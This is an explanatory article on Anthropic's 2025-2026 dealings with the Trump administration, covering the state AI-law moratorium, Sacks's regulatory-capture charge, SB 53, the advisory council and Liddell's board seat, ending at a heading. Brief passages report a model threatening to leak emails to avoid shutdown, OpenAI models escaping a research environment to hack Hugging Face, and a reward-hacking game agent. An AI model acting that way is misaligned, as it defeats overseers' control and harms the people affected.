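# Anthropic's outreach to Republicans and Chris Liddell's appointment to its board

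## Background: Anthropic and the Trump administration before October 2025

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. During 2025 it quarrelled with Donald Trump's second administration over who should regulate AI and how, while selling its products to the same government and seeking support from Republicans. The two sides had been at odds since at least May. In August 2025 Anthropic formed a national security advisory council with members from both parties. In October the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the firms they govern instead of the public. In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board.

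### The company and the AI czar

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 with a narrower focus on AI safety. Chief executive Dario Amodei had left OpenAI over safety concerns, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*. His company builds some of the most capable AI systems, and he has warned that future AI could help produce biological weapons or act on its own in ways that threaten humanity.

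Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter of the Delaware Code, the law in a state where many US companies incorporate, directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. This duty leaves directors considerable discretion. They meet it with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve, and only stockholders with a sizeable holding can sue to enforce it. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that directors of public benefit corporations need not maximize stockholder value when they approve a change of control, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*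 (2026) reported. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, gave Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation as one reason the company speaks up on policy, which the law permits but does not require.

Sacks is a venture capitalist, a former chief operating officer of PayPal and a co-host of the *All-In* podcast, according to Nover, in *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*. In June 2024 he hosted a Trump fundraiser at his San Francisco home, and that December the president-elect made him "AI and crypto czar", an informal title for the White House's special adviser on both subjects. Fortune (2024) expected him largely to help deregulate cryptocurrency and act as a liaison between Trump, Congress and the agencies. He worked part-time as a special government employee, limited to 130 days' service, and spread his days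 out until March 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. He wanted light regulation of AI, with as little as possible coming from the states. He argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would stifle American innovation and could cause the country to lose a global race, Fortune (2025) reported.

### The fight over the state-law moratorium

In the first half of 2025, the House of Representatives passed a version of Trump's tax and spending package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", that barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress had written few AI laws, so states had been writing their own. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, a report for the news site Semafor, counted 600 state AI bills in 2024, of which 100 became law.

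Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, backed the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described it as the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. OpenAI and Google also pushed for it, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would leave firms unsure what was legal, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* quoted the White House as saying that such a patchwork would "sow chaos and slow innovation".

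Anthropic, by contrast, opposed the moratorium. On 30 May 2025 Albergotti reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the company was lobbying members of Congress against it. This was riskier than opposing an ordinary bill, because the moratorium was part of the president's main piece of legislation. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* described Anthropic as opposing the Big Beautiful Bill itself. Amodei later insisted that the company had objected to only one provision in the bill.

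He made his case publicly in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June. AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, he wrote, and "in 10 years, all bets are off" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He argued that a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, with no federal law to replace them, could leave nobody overseeing AI during the years that mattered most. As evidence of risk, he described an Anthropic test in which the company's latest model, faced with being shut down, threatened to reveal private emails if the shutdown went ahead.

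Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead of the moratorium. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, developers of the most capable models would have to publish how they test them, how they reduce the risks, and what requirements a model must meet before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies, but no federal law required them to. States could pass narrow disclosure rules until Congress enacted a national standard, which would override them.

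Amodei and Sacks both said they disliked a patchwork of state AI laws, but they differed over whether states should have to stop before Congress acted. The moratorium would stop states from regulating at once, whether or not Congress later passed a law, while Amodei's plan would leave them free to regulate until it did. Which approach looks reasonable depends a good deal on how likely one thinks Congress is to pass an AI law and how much harm one expects from a few years of state rules.

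The essay immediately drew an objection that Sacks would take up in the autumn. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that people should be wary when the head of an established firm asks for more regulation, and that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. A month later, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed rules that would exempt smaller developers, with example cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Covered companies would have to publish a safety framework and a summary of each model's tests, and lying about compliance would be illegal. Start-ups would fall below those thresholds, but Anthropic would have had to change very little, since it already did roughly what the proposal would require of its rivals.

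A year later, Amodei gave his reasons for asking for so little. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules risked imposing paperwork while missing the real hazards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he now asks for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases.

The moratorium failed in the Senate, mostly because of Republican opposition. The Senate's version tied the ten-year ban to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. PBS reported that a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, wrote to Congress against it. According to The Markup (2025), the few Republicans in Congress who opposed it cited deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, and their opposition was enough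 to defeat it because Democrats were united and the Republican majority was slim.

Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save the state AI moratorium by agreeing with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it from ten years to five. Cruz said that Trump had called this "a terrific agreement", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. According to Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), Blackburn then backed out, citing problems with the language, and on the evening of 30 June she, Republican Susan Collins and two Democrats proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99-1 early the next morning. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

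The Senate had been less united than the 99-1 vote suggests. Cruz thought his compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stuck to it, and the vote came only after that compromise had collapsed. The vote is also weak evidence of Anthropic's influence. Albergotti had predicted in May that the company's lobbying probably wouldn't make much difference, because the measure faced high hurdles anyway. The Washington Examiner later credited Anthropic's lobbyists with part of the victory, but it traced no senator's vote to them, and the dissenting Republicans mostly had different reasons from Amodei's. The episode certainly left the White House resentful of Anthropic. The administration also kept pursuing the idea, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to curb the states' power to regulate AI, which Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends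 mixed signals* (2026) shows him holding up for the cameras.

### Biden's officials, Gulf chips and lost jobs

Albergotti heard about other complaints besides the moratorium in May 2025. Officials at a White House meeting also objected to whom Anthropic was hiring. His account of the meeting relies on one unnamed person, but the hires are a matter of record. Tarun Chhabra had coordinated technology policy at Joe Biden's National Security Council. Elizabeth Kelly had worked at Biden's National Economic Council. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, was advising Anthropic from outside.

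Some Republicans had been suspicious of this circle well before 2025. Buchanan had joined the Biden White House from a Georgetown University research centre funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major early investor in Anthropic. In 2024 Cruz, who later defended the moratorium in the Senate, wrote to federal agencies that large AI companies were shaping Biden's policy "from the inside" to hold back competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described these links and included Buchanan's response that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff. The article also conceded that donors often just fund people who already agree with them. Still, an official who had read Cruz's letters would have been easy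 to persuade that Anthropic still represented the last administration's policy.

Anthropic did employ Republicans. Albergotti named two, the lobbyist Mary Croghan and the legislative analyst Benjamin Merkel. Croghan had been a senior Republican staffer on the judiciary committee, but Albergotti appears to have been wrong about Merkel. The Daily Beast described him as Biden's liaison to the Senate, and the White House (2024) staff list for July 2024 has a Benjamin D. Merkel in that job.

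The Trump administration had a second reason to object to Buchanan. He had helped design the "diffusion rule", a January 2025 Biden regulation that limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including the Gulf states. The Trump administration reversed this policy and agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of these chips, reasoning that this would draw both countries closer to the United States and crowd out China. Buchanan opposed the deal, according to one person who spoke to Albergotti.

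It is less clear whether he did so on Anthropic's behalf, but the company held a similar position. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which Anthropic published in April, had recommended that the government keep the diffusion rule and tighten parts of it. Countries in the rule's middle tier could buy the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic wanted that limit lowered to make smuggling harder. It also wanted middle-tier countries with well-guarded data centres to be able to get more chips through agreements between governments, which left room for some kind of Gulf deal. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was milder in public. He compared data centres abroad to factories that could make both cars and tanks, and said the United States would have to look very closely at their security.

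Amodei's prediction that AI would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years also annoyed White House staff. Sacks called it "headline-grabbing" on his podcast. The administration was promoting AI as a source of growth, and a forecast of heavy job losses from one of the industry's leading executives undercut that message.

### The Republican whom Anthropic did not hire

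Anthropic knew that its Biden hires had been poorly received, and in June 2025 it nearly responded by hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. The Information reported that the company was close to making the hire after months of searching. After further internal discussion, Anthropic called it off and promoted Sarah Heck, an employee who had worked in the Obama administration. Clark later said that another person would join under Heck as the company's main contact in Washington, but declined to say which party that person came from.

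The reason Anthropic changed its mind is not public. Heck was already on the staff, which may be the whole explanation. But the timing was poor, because the moratorium fight was at its height and people in the administration had complained about this kind of appointment. A Republican in that post would have spoken for the company to the White House every week, which an outside council or a single board member does not normally do.

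### Contracts and praise in the same summer

The government still bought Claude. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced an agreement worth up to $200 million for Anthropic to spend two years building prototypes for national security work. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explained that this was an "other transaction agreement", a contract for research and prototypes that is exempt from some of the usual procurement rules. According to Anthropic, Claude was already running on classified networks through the data company Palantir. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, arranged for agencies in all three branches to use Claude for up to a year for $1 each (GSA, 2025).

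Amodei later cited both deals as proof of good relations, but they are weaker evidence than they look because Anthropic's competitors got similar ones. The $200 million was the most the Pentagon could pay under the contract, and the Pentagon office gave Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI the same terms on the same day (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI had struck a nearly identical $1 deal the week before Anthropic's, according to Engadget's *Anthropic offers its Claude AI model to the federal government for $1*. Still, the deals count against the idea that the administration was shutting the company out in the summer of 2025, whatever its AI staff were saying in meetings.

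Anthropic also praised the administration where it could. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July, Anthropic welcomed the faster permits for data centres and power plants, the push to get AI into federal agencies and the support for safety research, and noted that many of the recommendations matched its own. Amodei attended an energy summit in Pennsylvania with Trump that month and reported a good conversation. But Anthropic's response to the Action Plan also called a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate had rejected weeks earlier, "too blunt an instrument", and urged the administration to reverse its decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China. Anthropic later backed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols, and its critics in Washington could hold that support against it.

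## David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture and Anthropic's reply

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to get laws that would help it against its competitors. The term for this, "regulatory capture", comes from an old theory in economics, where it has a more precise meaning than it came to have online.

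### What regulatory capture means

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation and get rules that mainly benefit themselves. A government can give firms money, let them fix prices, hold back substitute products or keep new competitors out. Keeping competitors out is worth a lot to a few firms, so they lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it. Stigler's evidence included state limits on the weight of trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways hauled freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

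Bruce Yandle added a complication in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states banned liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked it because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers quietly profited without having to cooperate with them.

Yandle's account allows one organisation to play both parts. Anthropic could gain from the laws it supports without lying in its warnings, and proof that it believes those warnings would not clear it of regulatory capture.

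### The exchange of October 2025

The exchange began when Clark, who runs Anthropic's policy work, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), the text of a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and, when the light goes on, finds that they are real creatures. He wrote that Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as though it were aware of being a tool. He recalled a 2016 experiment in which an AI agent learned to drive a video-game boat in circles to collect points, repeatedly setting it on fire and never finishing the race. He thought today's chatbots had the same basic problem of chasing the wrong goal. He also said AI was starting to write parts of the software that would build its successors.

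Clark said he was "deeply afraid", though also optimistic. He made the mild proposal that the public should force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. But he also wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", a line Sacks could have cited to support his charge.

Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The next day, Lee argued in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025), that the administration was targeting the company for its beliefs. Sacks denied it. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White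 House backlash* (2025), he pointed out that the White House had just approved the Claude app for government use, and said that Anthropic's own strategy was to present itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration".

Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine. He said Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted.

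Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, then defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". His support probably did little to help the company with Republicans. Hoffman also had a financial stake in Anthropic through his venture capital firm, Greylock, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "dirty tricks against President Trump". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, joined in and accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

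On 21 October Amodei published a long statement listing the company's government contracts and its Republican advisers. He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them used Claude. He rejected the argument that state laws would give China the lead, and said that selling it American chips was the greater danger.

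### The "woke AI" accusation

Sacks also accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported. The accusation concerns both Claude's politics and state law.

On Claude's politics, Amodei cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less biased than most of its main competitors. He also cited a Stanford study from May in which users rated many other companies' models as more biased. Both studies compare Claude with its competitors, so they don't show that it is neutral, and Amodei conceded that no model is fully balanced in every reply. The Manhattan Institute's result is more useful because the institute had no political reason to flatter Anthropic, though it tested a model that the company had since replaced.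 In November, Fortune reported that Anthropic had scored its own latest model at 94% for political even-handedness.

The claim about state law is weaker. SB 53 deals with mass casualties, billion-dollar damage and loss of control over AI, and has no rule about a model's political views. Colorado's 2024 law on "high-risk" AI, which covers important decisions about people, would have been a better target. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), no state passed a law as broad in 2025.

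### Are the warnings exaggerated?

Sacks's posts were short and did not spell out his full argument, which depends on four claims: that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI, that it is mainly responsible for the state bills, that the resulting laws burden start-ups more than they burden Anthropic, and that Anthropic supports them for that reason.

Anyone who thinks the dangers of AI are overblown can easily criticize Clark's talk of creatures. *AI as Normal Technology* makes a more serious case, arguing that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Amodei has since moved closer to the optimists, at least on jobs. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported that he had toned down his prediction of mass white-collar job losses and now called AI a multiplier of output.

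Events have supported Anthropic's position on security. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Clark had warned of roughly this sort of behaviour about nine months earlier. The incident makes "fear-mongering" a poor description of warnings about AI systems that act on their own, though it doesn't establish that AI threatens humanity. SB 53 is also hardly drastic. It makes companies publish their safety plans, so someone could believe that AI is a normal technology and still support it.

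### Who was responsible for the state bills?

Sacks was right that states were proposing AI laws at a remarkable rate. They introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, and 1,080 in 2025, according to its *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025).

Few of these bills had much to do with Anthropic's campaign. In the 2025 count, 301 were about deepfakes. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common theme was the public sector, with 223 bills. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only 210 bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI, and named five states with bills on frontier models, the most capable systems: California, New York, Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois. The Consumer Federation of America cited a narrower count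 of 56 bills that set general rules for private companies, six of which had passed by July.

SB 53 also did not originate with Anthropic. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier-model bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the new bill in January 2025, and the state senate passed it 37-0 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, less than a week before the final votes.

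Sacks's case is stronger when limited to frontier-model laws. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to support SB 53 publicly, and its work on the revenue exemption suggests that it helped shape the bill before endorsing it. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had also helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The moratorium Anthropic had lobbied against would have stopped nearly all of these bills. But that lobbying probably made little difference to the 99-1 vote, so the company can't be "principally responsible" for what the states did afterwards.

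Sacks's accusation became more accurate over time. By July 2026 Anthropic was openly pushing states to pass tougher laws. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for the company, told WIRED that month that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

### Who has to do what under SB 53

SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The great majority of AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and have no duties under the law, whatever their revenue. The table shows the duties of three imaginary companies that have each trained a model above the threshold.

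| Duty | $10 million revenue | $400 million revenue | $5 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus summaries of its risk tests |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus an anonymous reporting channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it yearly | No | No | Yes |
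| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes |
| Pay fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | No | Yes |

The first two companies have identical duties because revenue affects a company's duties only if it exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law also counts affiliates' revenue, so a lab with $400 million in revenue that belonged to a large technology company would have all the duties in the last column.

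Amodei overstated the exemption when he said the law applied only to the very largest companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. But a smaller developer's report is little more than a fact sheet, and a company with $10 million in revenue is unlikely to have trained a frontier model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that about five to eight companies, including Anthropic, fell under the law. Sacks's claim is therefore wrong for ordinary start-ups, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors.

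### What can still be said for Sacks

His argument is stronger for mid-sized companies. Writing a safety framework and running risk tests costs them about as much as it costs larger ones. At a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million and 0.1% for one with $5 billion. Anthropic's extra cost was smaller still because, according to its endorsement, the law would "formalize practices" that the company already followed.

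Among companies of similar size, SB 53 also stops a competitor from saving money by cutting its safety work. Anthropic openly made this argument, writing that without the law labs might feel pressure to drop their safety programmes to compete, and that SB 53 would create "a level playing field". That may well be good policy, but it also benefits Anthropic commercially, because the company had already chosen to spend money on safety.

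Each new state law adds to companies' compliance work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* noted that New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is. Illinois went further and required outside audits. The legal site Terms.Law (2026) called the states' move from self-reporting to outside auditing in roughly ten months a "ratchet", and warned that legislatures copy one another's definitions. A company with a large legal department can handle three sets of rules more easily than one that has just crossed the threshold.

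The thresholds could fall. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and the legislature stated in the law that smaller companies' models might need rules in future. The federal framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June sets its computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. It would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending, but the spending test could include a well-funded challenger with hardly any revenue, which faces lighter requirements under SB 53. WIRED named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral as start-ups that had raised billions of dollars and might soon cross such thresholds.

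Anthropic's framework would let the government, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic could comply by switching Claude off on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no way to recall the copies. Fernandez said that none of the state bills Anthropic had endorsed singled out open models, but a rule that doesn't mention open models can still burden them more than closed ones.

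### Motive and effect

None of this shows that Anthropic supports regulation in order to hurt its competitors. Amodei's point about start-up customers doesn't disprove the charge, because the start-ups that buy Claude are mostly not the few that might replace it. Anthropic's record on revenue thresholds is better evidence against the charge. Its first proposal, in July 2025, suggested a cut-off of around $100 million, and it then supported a California law that set the figure at $500 million and so exempted more companies.

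Anthropic has also opposed legal protections that a company seeking regulatory capture would probably want. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* reports that Anthropic lobbied against an Illinois bill, supported by OpenAI, to protect AI companies from liability for large-scale harm. Anthropic's own framework says that obeying federal rules should not make a company immune from state law, the kind of protection that often leads large companies to favour regulation.

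Some of Anthropic's other lobbying looks more self-interested. In June 2026 it complained to the US government that the Chinese company Alibaba had extracted information from Claude to build its own models. According to WIRED, some researchers said Anthropic wanted a ban on Chinese open-weight models so that American businesses using them would switch to Claude. The complaint could be true even if a ban would help Anthropic's sales.

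Sacks's motives are open to the same question, since he was a venture capitalist working in the White House when he accused Anthropic of bending policy to its own interest. 404 Media wrote that many critics of the AI industry would agree with his point about stoking fear out of self-interest, but that it would be "far more compelling" from someone else.

On the evidence, Anthropic most likely believes its warnings and also gains somewhat from the laws it supports, which would make it mostly a Baptist and partly a bootlegger in Yandle's terms. A legislator who wants to guard against capture would do better to examine the details of each bill, especially who has to pay, than to try to determine Amodei's motives.

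### The "DMV for AI", August 2026

Sacks kept attacking Anthropic after leaving his White House post. According to *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), from the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America, he had also revived the complaint about Biden officials who went to work for Anthropic that March, in a post that drew nearly 60 million views. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposal for mandatory testing, modelled on the rules for aeroplanes, would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

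In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the supposed remark hubristic and repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

Amodei, who rarely uses social media, answered on X on 15 August. He wrote that treating all regulation as a way of concentrating power was too simple, because the effect depends on the rule. He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. It wanted stricter tests for the most advanced models than for those behind them. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power anyway, because the best models need enormous computing resources, and that open-weight models help only somewhat because they shift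 power to whoever has the most chips. He also said that SB 53 "completely" exempted companies below its revenue threshold, but the law does not exempt them completely.

Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long waits. He argued that American companies would have to wait for approval of their models while China built its own without such constraints. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

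Kahn, who sided mostly with Amodei, answered the charge by pointing out that large restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small ones do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited, since opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars and there are already very few frontier AI companies.

The queue that Sacks described would delay the leading labs first, so it would be an odd thing for a leading lab to want if it aimed to protect its position. A challenger could meanwhile gain ground under lighter rules. Once it caught up, though, it would face the same tests with less money and less experience of passing them, just as it became a real threat to Anthropic. The proposed framework tries to limit favouritism by holding equally capable models to the same standards and letting companies challenge decisions in court. By then,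 Sacks's objection also applied to the Trump administration, which was reportedly planning to test frontier models before their release. Amodei said he was "very supportive" of the idea.

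## The advisory council and Chris Liddell's board seat

Anthropic had started recruiting prominent Republicans before Sacks accused it of regulatory capture. Five of them joined an advisory council in August 2025, and Chris Liddell joined the board of directors in February 2026. The company's managers can ignore an adviser's opinions, but a director votes on its biggest decisions, including who should be chief executive, and has the right under Delaware law to inspect its books.

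Directors also owe the company legal duties. They must inform themselves before they decide, and their duty of loyalty requires them to put the company and its stockholders ahead of their own interests and those of their friends. A director who did the White House a favour at Anthropic's expense would breach that duty.

One director can do little alone, though, because the board decides by majority vote and a single member cannot promise the government anything on Anthropic's behalf without the company's authorisation. Directors and advisers differ less in their political contacts than in their legal powers, since an adviser can call a former colleague in Washington as easily as a director can.

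### The council of August 2025

Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025. According to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, the members would help the company find and develop uses of AI for the US government and closely allied democracies, in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. Members would also help Anthropic build partnerships with public bodies and develop industry standards for national security work. The council's role did not include state AI laws, the subject on which Anthropic and the White House disagreed most.

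The council had eleven founding members. The table sorts them by whom they worked for, which does not always match their party registration.

| Group | Member | Main government or political role |
|---|---|---|
| Trump appointees | Patrick Shanahan | Acting defence secretary, and before that deputy secretary |
| | Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons |
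| | Josh Hodges | Senior director at the National Security Council, later adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson |
| Other Republicans | Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri |
| | Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain |
| Democrats and Biden appointees | David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA |
| | Christopher Fonzone | Assistant attorney general, and general counsel to the director of national intelligence |
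| | Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration |
| | Mike Kuiken | Adviser to Senate leader Chuck Schumer |
| | Jon Tester | Senator for Montana |
| Career official | Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency |

On this count the council has five people from each side and one career official, so Anthropic could fairly call it bipartisan. Each party has a former senator, a former head of the nuclear agency and a former adviser to a congressional leader, so the balance was evidently deliberate. Fontaine is the hardest member to assign to a side. He runs a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, and Anthropic lists posts at the National Security Council and the State Department among his government jobs. He also worked for McCain, one of Trump's best-known Republican critics.

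The council was bipartisan, but Trump's staff may still have disliked it. Only three of its eleven members had worked for Trump, all in his first term. Cohen, Fonzone and Hruby had served Biden until January 2025, seven months before the announcement. White House officials had complained in May that Anthropic was hiring Biden's people, and they could easily have seen the council as another example. The council did give Anthropic some names to cite, and Amodei listed the company's Republican advisers when he replied to Sacks in October.

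The council was formed seven weeks before Sacks's accusation, so it can't have been a response to that, though it could have been a response to the earlier complaints. But the members' backgrounds suggest that Anthropic mostly wanted help with customers. Anthropic had signed its agreement with the Pentagon six weeks before forming the council, and nearly all the members had worked on defence, intelligence or nuclear weapons. Tester had chaired the Senate subcommittee that oversaw $800 billion in defence and intelligence spending. Shanahan had spent three decades at Boeing and sat on the board of Leidos, a large defence contractor.

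Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market. The company already sold Claude Gov, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests involving classified material. New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* said the council aimed to deepen ties with Washington, and noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar one. The two accounts are compatible, since a company that sells to the Pentagon needs people there to trust it.

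Members also differed in what they could legally do for Anthropic. Federal law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years after they leave office. Tester left in January 2025, so he could explain to Anthropic how Congress pays for defence technology but could not lobby Congress on the company's behalf. Blunt, who had left two years earlier, could do both. Advice to a company normally stays private, so outsiders can't easily judge what the council has achieved.

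One council member, Fontaine, had power over the company through his separate role as a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. He therefore had a say in who sat on the board when Liddell joined it.

### A finance chief who had worked for Trump

Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment on 13 February 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) called him "a seasoned finance executive" and credited him with a key role in taking General Motors public.

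That share offering was in November 2010, little more than a year after the carmaker came out of bankruptcy with the US government as its majority owner. It raised more than $20 billion and let the Treasury start selling its stake. Liddell had therefore already managed a listing of that size in which the government had a direct interest.

In Trump's first term, Liddell directed the American Technology Council, a White House body that worked to modernise the government's technology. As deputy chief of staff for policy coordination, he also helped oversee technology, economic and regulatory initiatives, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). He has served on several presidential transition teams, which prepare a new administration before inauguration day, and has written a book about transitions. When he joined Anthropic,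 he was also a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a nuclear fusion company, and of the Council on Foreign Relations.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised Liddell's career "at the intersection of technology, public service, and governance" and said the board wanted that kind of judgement as AI's effect on society grew. Liddell said he had learned that "the governance of transformative technologies matters as much as the technologies themselves". Neither mentioned Trump or a share offering in these statements. CMOtech noted that Anthropic did not outline any committee role for Liddell.

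### How the board is elected and who chose Liddell

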